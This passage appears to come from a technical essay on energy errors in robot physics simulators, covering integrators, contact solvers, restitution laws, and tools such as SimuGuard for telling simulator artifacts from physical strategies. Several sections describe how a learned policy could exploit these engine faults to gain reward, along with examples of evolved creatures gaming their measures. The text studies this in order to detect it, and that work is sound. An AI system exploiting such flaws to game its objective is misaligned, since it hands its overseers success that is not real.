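The identity does assume that the inertia is constant, which isn't true of an arm described by its joint angles. For a single joint with inertia I(q), the same algebra gives, to first order in h,

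U per cycle ≈ ½h·∮ I′(q)·v² dv

A joint that turns forwards gains energy if it speeds up while its inertia is rising and slows down while its inertia is falling. For example, a crank with inertia 1 + ½·sin q kg·m², which a motor turns at 5 + sin q rad/s, gains about 0.04 J per turn at a 2 ms step. The gain is proportional to the step size rather than its square, because the semi-implicit rule isn't symplectic in these coordinates.

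### Timed bounces

Contact also breaks the theorem's assumption that forces are smooth. A simple model of the floor is a one-sided spring that pushes up with force k times depth when the ball is below the surface and exerts no force when it is above. With k = 100,000 N/m and h = 2 ms, a 1 kg ball arriving at 3 m/s moves 6 mm per step and sinks just under 10 mm. The floor pushes with up to about 960 N, so the calculation ignores the ball's weight during contact. Here hω is 0.63, well within the stability limit.

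Above the surface and below it, the floor's force is linear and the trapezoid rule is exact. The only errors come from the two steps that cross the surface. If the ball goes from height a to depth p on the way in, and from depth q to height b on the way out, then

U per bounce = ½k·(b·q − a·p)

The ball loses energy when it enters the floor and gains energy when it leaves. If a step ends exactly on the surface, the ball loses no energy on entry. It then comes up to a depth of 5.38 mm, and the next step takes it to a height of 0.76 mm, so it gains 0.204 J, or 4.5 percent of its original 4.5 J. If its last free position is 1.2 mm above the surface, it loses 3.6 percent.

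| Last free position above the floor (mm) | Speed on leaving (m/s) | Energy change (J) | Energy change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.067 | +0.204 | +4.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.013 | +0.040 | +0.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.960 | −0.120 | −2.7 |
| 1.2 | 2.946 | −0.161 | −3.6 |
| 2.4 | 2.976 | −0.071 | −1.6 |
| 3.6 | 3.007 | +0.020 | +0.4 |
| 4.8 | 3.037 | +0.111 | +2.5 |
| 5.4 | 3.052 | +0.157 | +3.5 |

The ball loses the most, 4.3 percent, at an offset of about 0.74 mm. Averaged over all offsets from 0 to 6 mm, it gains only 0.07 percent. The gains and losses nearly cancel because the rule still preserves area on the plot of position against velocity. A gain at every offset would spread the outgoing states over a larger area than the incoming ones.

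A policy can still control the ball's landings when the integrator preserves area. The motor can push the ball for one step, then apply an equal and opposite push 100 steps later. Shifting the landing by 3 mm, the most the policy ever needs, takes only 7.5 N per push. The work formula includes both pushes, so they create no false gain. The timing doesn't have to be perfect, because any offset between 5.1 and 6 mm yields a gain of at least 3 percent.

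The percentages are the same at any speed if the offset is the same fraction of the distance per step. A policy that always lands the ball on the surface therefore multiplies its energy by 1.045 per bounce, or by about 2.4 after 20 bounces. It could instead slow the ball back to 3 m/s after each bounce and absorb 0.204 J every time. With about 0.6 seconds between landings, that is a third of a watt, roughly 70 times the power of the first pendulum cycle.

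The gain is still much smaller than the 40 percent we would get by applying the earlier estimate for Cheney's robots to this ball. The semi-implicit rule removes most of that energy during the rest of the contact.

### Step lengths that depend on the state

The terms at the ends of neighbouring steps cancel only if the steps have the same length. Whenever the length changes from h_old to h_new, the total acquires another term:

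−½·(h_new − h_old)·V′(x)·v

V′(x)·v is the rate at which potential energy rises. Shortening the step while a spring stretches therefore adds energy, and so does lengthening the step while the spring relaxes.

An engineer might reasonably shorten the steps when forces are large. For the spring with ω = 10 rad/s, this could mean 10 ms steps near the middle of its motion and 5 ms steps beyond 71 percent of its greatest stretch or compression. The spring crosses these limits four times per oscillation and gains about 2.5 percent in energy each time, or roughly 10 percent per oscillation, without a motor. If a motor absorbs the surplus, the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

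Richardson and Finn (2011), in *Symplectic integrators with adaptive time steps*, studied a related case in which the step follows a fixed schedule, h(t) = h₀·(1 + ε·cos ω_s t). For a spring with angular frequency ω under the semi-implicit rule, they found that the energy grows exponentially if

|ω − ω_s/2| < ω²h₀ε/4

The danger of energy growth is greatest when the step varies at about twice the spring's frequency. In one simulation, the step varied by 40 percent around 0.05 s and the motion spiralled outwards. The integrator remained symplectic, but a circle of starting states stretched into a long, thin ellipse of the same area, so some states gained energy while others lost it.

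If the step length depends on position or velocity, even that structure is generally lost. Richardson and Finn show that the equations the integrator solves are then no longer in standard Hamiltonian form, so a symplectic method offers no guarantee. *FROST* (2020), which describes an integrator for gravity simulations, adds that setting each step's length using only the state at its start also destroys time symmetry.

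*Variable Timestep Integrators for Long-Term Orbital Integrations* tests a sensible-looking rule that shortens the timestep as a planet approaches its star, in proportion to distance to the power 3/2, and finds that it ruins the integrator's good energy behavior. *Decreasing Computing Time with Symplectic Correctors in Adaptive Timestepping Routines* (2010) halves the step only once, after 10,000 simulated years. The energy error shrinks, but even this single change makes the integrator follow a different modified system from the one it followed before.

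A policy can't use this method in a robot engine with a fixed time step. In an engine that adjusts one step for the whole machine, as Sims's simulator did, a policy could try to shake a light limb to shorten the steps for everything else. It would have to time the shaking to the cycle of a heavier, springy part.

### A contact solver that stops early

Many engines solve contacts by projected Gauss–Seidel (PGS), which updates them one at a time in repeated passes. Each update changes one contact's impulse by δ, which changes the separation speed there from u to u′ and the kinetic energy by δ·(u + u′)/2.

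Without friction, bounce or overlap correction, the solver adds a push only when the surfaces are approaching, and the push brings their relative speed to zero, so it removes energy. The solver takes back part of an earlier push only when the surfaces are separating, which slows the separation and also removes energy. A solver of this kind that starts from zero impulses can therefore stop after any number of updates without adding energy, though the bodies may sink into each other.

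The argument fails if the engine starts from the previous step's impulses, which it may do because they are usually close to the answer. Suppose two 1 kg balls are stacked, and a motor presses the upper one down with 500 N. At a 2 ms step, each contact carries an impulse of 1 newton-second. When the motor switches off, the correct impulses drop to zero, ignoring the small weight of the balls, but the old ones would throw the upper ball up at 1 m/s.

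If the solver handles the floor contact first and stops after one pass, both balls rise at 0.5 m/s with a combined energy of 0.25 J. The motor has done no work, because nothing moved while it pressed. A policy could let the balls settle and repeat this indefinitely. Each extra solver pass divides the energy by four, so after ten passes about a millionth of a joule remains. Long chains and tall stacks converge more slowly, because each pass may carry a correction only part of the way through them.

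### Pushing overlapping bodies apart

Engines that allow overlap have to remove it, and a common method adds a term to the contact speed. Box2D (2024), an article about the two-dimensional engine of that name, gives the impulse as

impulse = −m·(u + 0.2·s/h)

where m is the effective mass, u the separation speed and s the gap, which is negative for an overlap. The solver therefore aims for a separation speed of 0.2·d/h, where d is the depth. The article calls 0.2 an arbitrary factor and warns that the method can create energy if nobody tunes it carefully. A factor of 1 gives the full speed of d/h described earlier. ODE has a similar setting for joints that have come apart, which fixes the share of the error to correct in the next step.

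If an engine corrects a fraction β of an overlap d in one time step h, a body at rest can leave with kinetic energy ½m·(βd/h)². How much energy a policy can gain depends on how the overlap arose. An ordinary landing at speed v produces an overlap of at most v·h, so the correction speed is at most β·v. With β = 0.2, a ball that shouldn't bounce leaves with no more than 4 percent of the energy it arrived with. But if the engine added the correction speed to the rebound speed, a ball that should rebound at 0.9·v could leave at up to 1.1·v, with 21 percent more energy than it arrived with.

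An overlap from another source can be much deeper than v·h. The contact detector may report an overlap that doesn't exist, which is how the PhysX ejections begin, or a limb may slip sideways into a thin part. If the depth is 20 mm and β is 0.2, a 1 kg body leaves with 2 J of kinetic energy at a 2 ms step and 8 J at a 1 ms step. To gain energy repeatedly, the policy must do less work creating the overlap than the engine does removing it.

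More solver iterations can make an ejection worse. With no robot in the simulation, Zhou and colleagues placed a can at 300 positions inside a basket where it could overlap the wall. The can left at 8.8 m/s with the benchmark's normal PhysX settings. When they raised the two iteration counts from 10 and 1 to 32 and 8, it left at 16.8 m/s, presumably because the solver came closer to the speed set by the overlap correction. The fault here is in that target speed, and running fewer iterations reduced its effect.

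A cap on the separation speed works better. In the same test, a cap of 1 m/s cut the exit speed to 1.4 m/s, and a cap of 0.1 m/s stopped the throws. The *Integration parameters* page in the documentation for Rapier, another engine, lists a default cap of 3, or 3 m/s in a scene measured in metres. A 1 kg body can still gain 4.5 J at that speed.

Some solvers correct positions without changing velocities. Comments in an older copy of Box2D's source code, hosted by the robotics project ROS, recommend a separate position solver for simulations that need higher fidelity. Correcting only positions avoids ejecting a body that has sunk into the floor, but lifting a 1 kg body out by 20 mm still adds 0.2 J of potential energy.

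### Friction with restitution

An engine can also gain energy from an impact law it computes perfectly. Newton's law of restitution makes two surfaces separate at e times their approach speed, with e between 0 and 1. Coulomb's law limits the friction impulse to μ times the normal impulse. Both laws are standard, and each removes energy when it acts alone. In 1983 Thomas Kane, a dynamicist at Stanford, described a double pendulum that gains energy when both laws act together, and he and David Levinson later included the example in a textbook.

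Glocker recomputed the example in *Energetic consistency conditions for standard impacts* (2013). Two uniform rods, each 2 m long and weighing 3 kg, hang end to end at 20 and 30 degrees from the vertical, and the lower tip hits the floor while sliding. With restitution e = 0.5 and friction μ = 0.5, the tip stops sliding and the kinetic energy rises from 0.278 to 0.442 J. With e = 0.7, the tip slides the other way after the impact and the energy reaches 0.767 J, almost 2.8 times its value before the impact.

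Glocker calculates the work of an impact as impulse times mean velocity, the same definition that U uses for motors. In the case where the tip stops, the two parts are:

Normal: ½ × 3.408 × (0.134 − 0.268) = −0.229 J
Friction: ½ × 1.468 × (0 + 0.534) = +0.392 J

Friction adds energy because the rods link vertical and horizontal motion. The floor's upward push alone would reverse the tip's sliding, from 0.53 m/s one way to about 1.19 m/s the other way. To leave the tip at rest, the friction impulse has to oppose that new motion, so it points in the direction the tip was originally sliding. In a real impact, which takes time, friction would first oppose the original sliding and then change direction, but the law replaces this process with one impulse.

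A simpler machine in the same paper shows the effect without friction. Two equal masses are joined by a one-way clutch that lets them move apart but not together. One mass hits a wall at speed v and rebounds at the same speed toward the other, which is at rest. The clutch forces the second mass to move at v too, so the kinetic energy doubles. Glocker shows that a friction contact behaves like a combination of such clutches, and that this explains the pendulum's gain.

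None of these calculations uses a time step, so a perfect integrator would make no difference. A policy could use motors in both hinges to absorb the surplus 0.16 J, swing the pendulum back to the same angles and speeds, and hit the floor again.

Several conditions guarantee that impacts don't add energy. Glocker proves that Newton's impact law adds no energy in systems without friction or clutches, or in any system if every restitution coefficient is zero. The law is also safe if the same coefficient applies to every contact direction, including friction. *Nonsmooth Mechanics Based on Linear Projection Operator* (2021) reaches a similar result for a law with one global coefficient between 0 and 1. Small enough coefficients are safe too, but the limit can be very low. For Kane's pendulum, Glocker's condition guarantees safety only when e is below about 0.0065.

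Aghili (2021), in *Frictional Impacts in Multibody Systems*, keeps Newton's law but limits the restitution or friction coefficient so that an impact can't add energy. His model first calculates the lowest friction coefficient at which the contact sticks, then chooses which coefficient to limit based on whether the contact sticks or slips.

William Stronge redefined the coefficient of restitution to compare the normal work the contact returns as the bodies spring apart with the work it absorbed as they pressed together. *The Painleve paradox in contact mechanics* (2016), a review of problems with friction in rigid bodies, says that under this definition every impact with a coefficient below one loses energy. It adds that energy consistency can also be proved for Poisson's older law, which compares impulses instead of work. However, Aghili cites cases in which Poisson's law also predicts an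 energy gain. The second part of Glocker's study (2014) proves consistency for all frictionless systems but only for some with friction, so a user of Poisson's law has to check which proof applies.

Wang, Su and Li (2025), in *Resolving Kane's Puzzle in Oblique Collisions of Rigid Bodies*, claim that all earlier repairs failed, which is hard to reconcile with these proofs. Their own solution covers a sphere that hits a fixed plane. They show that if friction always equals μ times the normal impulse, the energy of sliding and spin rises whenever

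α = ½·(1 + mr²/J)·μ·(1 + e)·v_normal/v_sliding

exceeds 1, where r is the radius and J the moment of inertia about the centre. But sliding already stops at α = ½. An engine that lets friction stop the sliding, and no more, avoids this gain without a new law. Kane's pendulum is the harder case, because it gains energy even when the tip ends at rest.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of proof can point out that some of these gains are small. A 1 ms step cuts the gain from the first pendulum cycle to 0.00016 J. For the one-sided floor, by the formula for U, the gain is at most ¼·(hω)² of the energy with which the ball leaves, which is 10 percent in the example and 0.1 percent at a step of 0.2 ms. But smaller steps don't help everywhere.

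| Source of energy | Effect of halving the time step |
|---|---|
| Pendulum driven at two speeds | A quarter of the gain per cycle |
| Timed bounce | A quarter of the largest possible gain |
| Step length that depends on the state | Half the gain per oscillation |
| Old impulses after a motor lets go | A quarter of the gain per release |
| Overlap of a given depth | Four times the energy |
| Friction with restitution | No change |

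Better integration and contact rules can prevent the energy gains that smaller time steps don't, and some of those that they do. The discrete-gradient method would remove the gains from the driven pendulum and the one-sided floor. For variable steps, Richardson and Finn tested two methods that restore the structure lost when the step size changes, and the energy errors stayed bounded. Designers can also cap the separation speed and choose a restitution law that provably loses energy.

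Ordinary damping also protects an engine. The best-timed bounce multiplies the ball's speed by 1.022, so a policy gains energy only if the floor would otherwise return more than 97.8 percent of the speed. On a floor that returns 90 percent of the speed, the ball loses 19 percent of its energy per bounce, and good timing only slows the loss. Most of a robot's contacts, such as feet on a floor or fingers on a cup, return much less speed than that.

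Advocates of search can answer that damping gives little protection against a 20 mm overlap, and that joint damping doesn't change what happens at the instant of impact in Kane's pendulum. The safest remedy for the pendulum is to set every restitution coefficient to zero. An engine with this setting can simulate a robot that walks or picks up cups, but not one that plays table tennis.

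## How to tell a physical strategy from a simulator artifact

Suppose a search finds a policy that appears to gain 2 joules per cycle. The engine may have a fault, or the tester may have left something out of the energy account. If the policy came from an ordinary search that rewards speed or height, it may also simply move in an unexpected way that would work on a real robot. The simplest tests to separate these cases need only the recording. Others need new simulations, and the most demanding needs the robot.

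### Finding the force that did the work

The recording shows the step in which U jumped. The tester can then calculate the work done by every force in that step, including the forces between bodies. For a contact, the work is the impulse times the mean of the separation speeds before and after the step.

Take the can that left its basket at 22 m/s in the episode that Zhou and colleagues describe. It has a mass of 10 g and was drifting at 0.2 m/s, so its kinetic energy rose by

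½ × 0.01 × (22² − 0.2²) = 2.42 J

No robot link touched the can, so the motors did no work on it. If the can sped up along its line of motion, the basket wall gave it an impulse of 0.218 newton-seconds. Multiplying that by the can's mean speed of 11.1 m/s gives the same 2.42 J. The 0.5 kg basket could have gained at most another 0.05 J from the recoil. U is therefore between 2.4 and 2.5 J, enough to lift the can about 25 metres.

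A contact can legitimately do positive work if it stored the energy earlier, as when a ball rebounds. The geometry rules this out here, because an overlap can grow only as fast as the bodies approach each other. The two pieces were 21 mm apart at the start of the 4 ms step, and the engine reported a 27.5 mm overlap at the end. Moving 48.5 mm in that time would take a speed of about 12 m/s, but the can was moving at 0.2 m/s and covered less than 1 mm, so the overlap was false.

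This comparison of depth and motion also works on other scenes. Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of suspicious episodes from RoboDojo, another robot benchmark. They found a real artifact in 15 of the 18 episodes where the overlap had grown faster than the motion could explain, but in only 8 of the 62 where the overlap was shallower than 3 mm.

Sometimes the energy builds up too gradually for any single step to stand out, as with the driven pendulum of the previous section, which gains 0.016 J over a whole cycle. The tester can still add up the work each force does over the cycle. Gravity should do no net work on a machine that returns to its starting state, so if it appears to have supplied 0.016 J, the error comes from the integrator.

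### Mistakes in the energy account

Before attributing an energy gain to the engine, the tester should check for energy left out of the accounting. For example, compressing a gripper spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m by 5 cm takes 1.25 J. If E omits the spring's energy, U falls by 1.25 J during compression and rises by the same amount on release, so the tester can detect the omission by repeating the cycle. A spring that starts compressed can still produce a one-time gain, and the penalty for ending far from the starting state applies to this gain only if that state includes the spring's length. The soft contacts mentioned earlier store much less energy. A finger that presses into a pad with 50 N and sinks 1 mm stores about 0.025 J.

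Benchmark code can also move things without a motor. Zhou and colleagues found that code in RoboCasa, a kitchen benchmark, sets the joint of a door between physics steps. If such code takes a door with an inertia of 1 kg·m² from rest to 1 rad/s, the door gains 0.5 J that the engine never computed. The tester can catch this by comparing the energy at the end of each step with the energy at the start of the next. Any difference is outside work and belongs in W. For a scripted body that follows a fixed path, the tester can find the work by multiplying each contact impulse by the body's velocity at the contact. A conveyor belt that moves at 1 m/s and drags a box with a force of 5 N does 5 J of work per second.

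Sometimes the energy error comes from the scene file. LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, stores 2,000 starting states. In 650 of them, objects sit up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or a table. MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s, which gives them up to 1.7 J of kinetic energy per kilogram. They come to rest before the policy acts, so an audit can exclude this energy by starting its measurement then.

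A log that records work only once per command can create a false energy gain, as in the earlier example of a part hitting a stop. In LIBERO, one command lasts 25 physics steps. The tester can check for this by calculating W from every step of a recording, then from every fifth step, then from every twenty-fifth. The motion is identical each time, so if U changes, the log is too coarse.

### Refining the time step

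If the account is right, the tester can simulate the episode again with half the time step and check whether the gain changes as the previous section predicts. If the gain is proportional to h^p, the power p is

p = log₂(gain at h ÷ gain at h/2)

For step sizes further apart, p is the logarithm of the gain ratio divided by the logarithm of the step ratio. In Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's Acrobot measurements, cutting the step from 0.2 to 0.01 s reduced the energy drift by a factor of about 234,000. This gives p ≈ 4.1, as expected for a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, so the drift is almost certainly integration error.

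When the step is halved, a fair replay holds each command for twice as many steps, so that it covers the same simulated time. The replay can still mislead if the gain depends on timing. The ball on the one-sided floor gains 4.5 percent when a 2 ms step ends exactly on the surface. With a 1 ms step, the same landing gains 1.0 percent, but a ball whose last free position is 0.4 mm higher loses 0.9 percent. Changing the step also changes the landing, because the semi-implicit rule with step length h places a falling ball ½·g·h·t too low after a time t. Halving the step from 2 to 1 ms raises the ball by 2.9 mm after 0.6 s of flight. A replay of the old commands could therefore show a loss at a step length where a policy with new timing would still produce a gain.

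Retraining the policy at the smaller step size avoids this problem. The tester starts the search from the old policy and compares the best gains at the two step sizes. This estimates how much energy any policy can still extract, whereas a replay only shows whether one motion depended on the step size. But a search may do worse at the smaller step size by chance, so each step size needs several searches. Retraining also takes far more compute than a replay, which needs only one episode.

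An energy gain that persists as the step size shrinks can still be a simulator artifact. Kane's pendulum gains the same energy at every step size because the error is in the impact law. A physical strategy should keep U at or below zero, apart from bounded swings, and its walking speed or jumping height should converge as the step size shrinks.

### A controlled rerun: the can and the basket

A controlled rerun replays an episode with the same commands and only one simulation setting changed. The most thorough published example is SimuGuard, an October 2026 tool. Zhou and colleagues built it because robot benchmarks count every failed episode against the policy, even when the policy puts an object in the right place and the engine then throws it out.

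Their main experiments use RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that runs on PhysX with a 4 ms step. They tested two neural policies, LingBot-VA and HyVLA, which turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. SimuGuard records every physics step and looks for suspicious motion in three stages:

1. **Contact.** The object has touched another body within the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and has changed velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Within 240 ms it must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container.
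2. **Gravity.** The tool compares the object's top speed over the next 0.1 s with the free-fall speed √(2gΔz), where Δz is the height it has dropped. It keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5.
3. **Carriers.** A robot that shoves a basket also moves the bread inside. The tool drops the event if the object is less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest body that touched both it and the robot.

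The gravity stage matters most when robots drop things. On 60 episodes from six tasks, it raised the tool's agreement with human raters from 39 to 58.

SimuGuard compares speeds and doesn't calculate work, so it can miss energy that an engine fault adds. A 10 g can reaches the minimum speed of 0.5 m/s with only 0.00125 J of kinetic energy, but a 5 kg box that a fault accelerates to 0.4 m/s gains 0.4 J and never becomes a candidate. A speed comparison may also flag legitimate motion. If two fingers squeeze a slippery 10 g object with 20 N and close by 5 mm, they do 0.1 J of work, and the object can shoot out at 4.5 m/s, several times faster than the fingers. Calculating the work would show that the energy came from the motors.

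#### Replaying exactly

A rerun is useful only if it matches the recording until the setting changes. Restoring a saved state isn't enough in PhysX, because the engine also keeps hidden information about current contacts. Runs that Zhou and colleagues restored in mid-contact ended up millimetres to centimetres away from the original. SimuGuard therefore rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor inputs from the first step. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 96 RoboTwin failures.

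Small omissions from a recording can make its replay fail. LIBERO's code changes the contact solver's initial guess before each step. When SimuGuard recorded that guess and wrote it back during replay, all 400 episodes matched, but without it, none of the 33 tested did. In RoboTwin, the success check uses the gripper opening that the policy commanded. Without that value, only 7 of 12 replays had the right outcome.

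#### Changing one setting

Zhou and colleagues first tried changing a setting from the beginning of an episode. This also turned failures without artifacts into successes, so they couldn't tell which setting mattered. They then made the change 0.1 s before the first artifact instead. The table covers LingBot-VA on the task of putting a can in a basket, where 21 of the 37 episodes with an artifact had failed.

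| Setting changed just before the artifact | Failures that then succeed (of 21) | Median top speed of the can (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Contact detection distance cut from 10 to 1 mm | 19 | 0.91 |
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 |
| Can ten times heavier | 14 | 3.72 |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 |

The success count is a poor guide to the cause. With more solver iterations, 12 failures became successes, but the can still moved very fast. Speed can also mislead when the can's mass changes. In the original recordings, the 10 g can had a median top speed of 7.89 m/s, which is 0.31 J of kinetic energy. Increasing its mass to 100 g lowered that speed to 3.72 m/s but raised the energy to 0.69 J, so the fault was worse when measured by energy.

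A rerun can also succeed by chance. When Zhou and colleagues let the policy take over again one second before the artifact, with the physics unchanged, 10 of the 21 failures became successes, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Even with fixed commands, two runs can diverge because of chaos. In a simulated double pendulum, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael saw a difference in the last digit grow tenfold every 32 steps. At that rate, a difference of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 0.01 after about 440 steps. A tester should therefore look at U in the first steps after the change, or repeat the rerun many times with tiny disturbances.

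It also helps to rerun episodes without an artifact as a control, to check whether the intervention itself changes outcomes. SimuGuard's most careful rerun caps only the ejected object's separation speed, for 0.3 s. Across the five RoboTwin tasks with the most artifacts, the cap turned 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact into successes. It also turned 10 of the 19 successes with an artifact into failures, partly because a can ejected without the cap sometimes lands back in the basket. The same cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact, so the cap itself does little harm.

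Leaving the cap on for entire episodes changed the task. On one of the five tasks, LingBot-VA's successes fell from 18 to 10 out of 20. A setting that suppresses an artifact may therefore help diagnose it but be unsuitable as a fix.

#### From the artifact to the line of code

In 99 artifacts on the can task, PhysX reported a median overlap of 21.5 mm. Removing that overlap in one 4 ms step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s, and the can's velocity typically changed by 4.36 m/s. In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the median gap between the two pieces at the start of the step was 15 mm.

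PhysX splits complicated shapes into convex pieces and finds the distance between two pieces with GJK, a standard algorithm that narrows down the closest points by building small triangles. A triangle that is almost a straight line gives unreliable results, so the code discards it. If two of its edges are ab and ac, PhysX 5.3.1 discards the triangle when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷

with lengths in metres. The left-hand side is four times the squared area, so the test rejects small triangles as well as thin ones. For a right triangle with two 1.8 cm sides, it equals 0.018⁴, or 1.05 × 10⁻⁷, and the code discards a perfectly good triangle. The pieces of a thin basket wall are about this small.

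Once the code has discarded the triangle, the algorithm can stop early with the wrong closest points. The engine then measures to the wrong side of a piece and records an overlap equal to the gap plus the thickness of the piece. The contact solver responds correctly to this false overlap and pushes the can away.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowers the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which a right triangle passes if its equal sides are longer than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran the contact code outside the simulator on the recorded positions. The code reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced when it used the old threshold, but none of them when it used the new one, which also left four genuine overlaps unchanged. Newer versions of PhysX therefore lacked the fault, but it remained in SAPIEN, the simulator that RoboTwin uses.

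#### The effect of the repair

The artifacts mostly affected five tasks that involve stacking bowls or putting objects into baskets. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact, compared with 12 of its 146 failures on the other 45 tasks. RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way.

Replaying old commands in the repaired engine was a poor test of the repair. The new threshold also slightly changes ordinary contacts while the robot grasps an object, and fixed commands can't adjust to that. Of 197 successful episodes without an artifact, 27 failed on replay. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran the policies again in the repaired engine. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on the five tasks, compared with 89 in the released engine, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell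 from 12 to 0.

The rise from 89 to 98 is weaker evidence than the disappearance of the artifacts. Of the 83 starting scenes that both engines ran, 8 succeeded only in the repaired engine and 2 only in the released one. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. HyVLA's larger sample is more convincing, since successes rose from 269 to 290 of 300 and episodes with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's successes hardly changed, going from 721 of 780 before the repair to 719 after, as one would expect if the repair affected only the false contacts.

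The new threshold doesn't stop PhysX from removing real overlaps violently. The threshold made no difference in the scene from Rigid IPC's tests where a heavy cube lands on a light one.

#### What people still have to judge

SimuGuard selects episodes, and human raters decide whether each one contains an artifact. Five robotics engineers watched 60 clips of the can task without knowing which ones the tool had flagged. They found implausible motion in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none of the other 20.

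The tool did much worse on RoboLab, an NVIDIA benchmark, and on RoboDojo, where only 26 and 30 percent of flagged episodes, respectively, contained a real artifact. Only one of 200 unflagged episodes contained an artifact. A simple rule that flags the fastest objects performed fairly close to SimuGuard. When Zhou and colleagues set the rule to flag as many RoboLab episodes as SimuGuard did, 20 percent of its flags were right and it found 65 percent of the artifacts, compared with 26 and 84 percent for SimuGuard.

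Raters can recognize a can that shoots out of a basket, but they can't see a joint gain a hundredth of a joule per turn. An energy account could measure that gain. It could also clear some strategies wrongly flagged as artifacts by showing which motor supplied the energy.

### Changing the solver or the engine

If a rerun is inconclusive, the tester can run the same scene in another solver. Zhou and colleagues did this with a tube that a robot had dropped onto a rack, saving the state one step before the tube flew off and resuming from there in the GPU and CPU versions of PhysX. The GPU version computed a contact about 13 mm deep, and the tube left at 2.6 m/s. The CPU version detected no overlap, and the tube stayed below 0.6 m/s. The GPU contact was false, because its contact points lay on a wall less than 5 mm thick, too thin for a 13 mm overlap.

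A single engine can even give inconsistent values for the same overlap. In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo reported that a mug and a plate in a microwave overlapped by 242.8 mm, but its distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s.

A strategy that works in two engines may still be an artifact. When Zhou and colleagues placed the can 20 mm deep in the floor of its basket, MuJoCo expelled it at 1.05 m/s and Bullet at 1.02 m/s. A real can could never start there, so the match reflects the engines' default settings more than physics. Raising Bullet's error correction to 0.8 increased the exit speed to 10.22 m/s. Two engines can also use the same incorrect law, such as the combination of restitution and friction in Kane's pendulum.

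A policy that works in one engine may fail in another because the friction or the motors differ slightly, so the failure doesn't prove that the original strategy was an artifact. If the tester retrains the policy in the second engine and it finds the same strategy, with all the energy accounted for, the strategy probably doesn't depend on a bug in the first engine.

### Physical strategies that look like cheating

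Some strategies look like exploits even though all the energy is accounted for. Sims's falling towers are one example. Some added a somersault to keep going, according to Lehman and colleagues. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measurement began. Peter Krcah later evolved creatures to jump, and rewarded them for how high their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole. They kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot into the air, and scored almost ten times as high as the real jumpers.

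A tall body can gain speed by converting its potential energy into kinetic energy as it falls. A rigid 1 m pole that topples without slipping has a tip speed of √(3gL), or 5.4 m/s, when it hits the ground. An object that falls freely from the same height reaches 4.4 m/s. The tip is 22 percent faster because the rest of the pole transfers energy to it. A test that flagged anything faster than free fall would misclassify this motion as an artifact, even though U stays at zero.

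Lehman and colleagues also describe a search for six-legged robot gaits that used each foot for a different share of the time. The researchers assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground, but the search found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The motors supply the energy, and nothing in the description requires a fault in the physics engine, though the gait was found in simulation.

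In another experiment, the researchers disabled a robot's gripper so that it couldn't open. The search found a policy that forced the fingers apart by hitting a box with the gripper, and the arm then carried the box around. The arm's motors can easily supply the energy needed to open the fingers. Whether a real gripper would open depends on its gears, because some gear trains turn when something pushes on the fingers and others lock. Checking the energy balance can't show which kind a gripper has, since energy can balance in both cases.

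A change to the simulator for a robot arm called OSCAR-6 accidentally disabled the main motor at the arm's base. The arm still reached its targets by turning its elbow slowly away and then whipping it back, which turned the whole robot. This strategy is physically possible if the base joint has friction, because friction holds the base still during the slow movement and gives way during the fast one. Without friction, moving the one elbow joint out and back would leave the base where it started, at any speed. So if the simulated base joint had no friction, a test of angular momentum would expose an artifact that an energy test could miss.

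### When a real controller adds energy

Real robots can also gain mechanical energy from computing in time steps. A known example is the haptic device, a motorized handle that lets people feel virtual objects. To imitate a wall, a computer reads the handle's position every T seconds, multiplies its depth in the wall by a stiffness K, and holds the resulting force until the next reading. Because the held force is out of date, it is too weak while the handle moves in and too strong while it moves out. The average delay is T/2, so at speed v the force error averages K·v·T/2 in the direction of motion, and the wall acts like a damper with a coefficient of −KT/2.

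Colgate and Schenkel (1994), in *Passivity of a class of sampled-data systems*, analysed when such a device is passive, meaning that it can't give its user more energy than the user has put in. Jazayeri and Tavakoli state their condition for a virtual wall as

b > KT/2 + B

where b is the handle's own damping and B is damping that the computer adds. Computed damping makes the requirement stricter, because the controller estimates velocity from past positions and its damping force arrives late in a fast vibration. Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, say that the original derivation wasn't completely rigorous and supply a proof.

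For a wall of 10,000 N/m, a 1 ms sampling period and no computed damping, the handle's damping b must exceed 5 N·s/m. If it is only 2 N·s/m, the device adds energy at about 3v² watts when the handle moves at speed v, or 0.03 W at 0.1 m/s, and the handle can start to buzz against the wall. The energy comes from the motor's power supply. A robot joint that holds a target position with a stiff controller can add energy in the same way.

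In a simulation of such a joint, the energy account should show positive work by the motor and no unexplained energy, U. A passive spring, such as a rubber foot, has no motor to supply the energy. If the engine lets the foot's force lag in the same way, the engine itself injects energy and U rises.

A coarse simulation can also hide a real energy gain. If the controller updates every T seconds and the engine moves the joint with the semi-implicit rule and a time step h, the same calculation gives a damping coefficient of −K·(T − h)/2. When T and h are both 1 ms, the simulated joint gains no energy on average, although the real one would. When h is reduced to 0.1 ms and T stays at 1 ms, the simulation shows 90 percent of the effect. The energy gain that appears as the step is refined is therefore physical in this case. The tester needs to keep the controller's sampling period fixed during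 refinement and log the motor's work.

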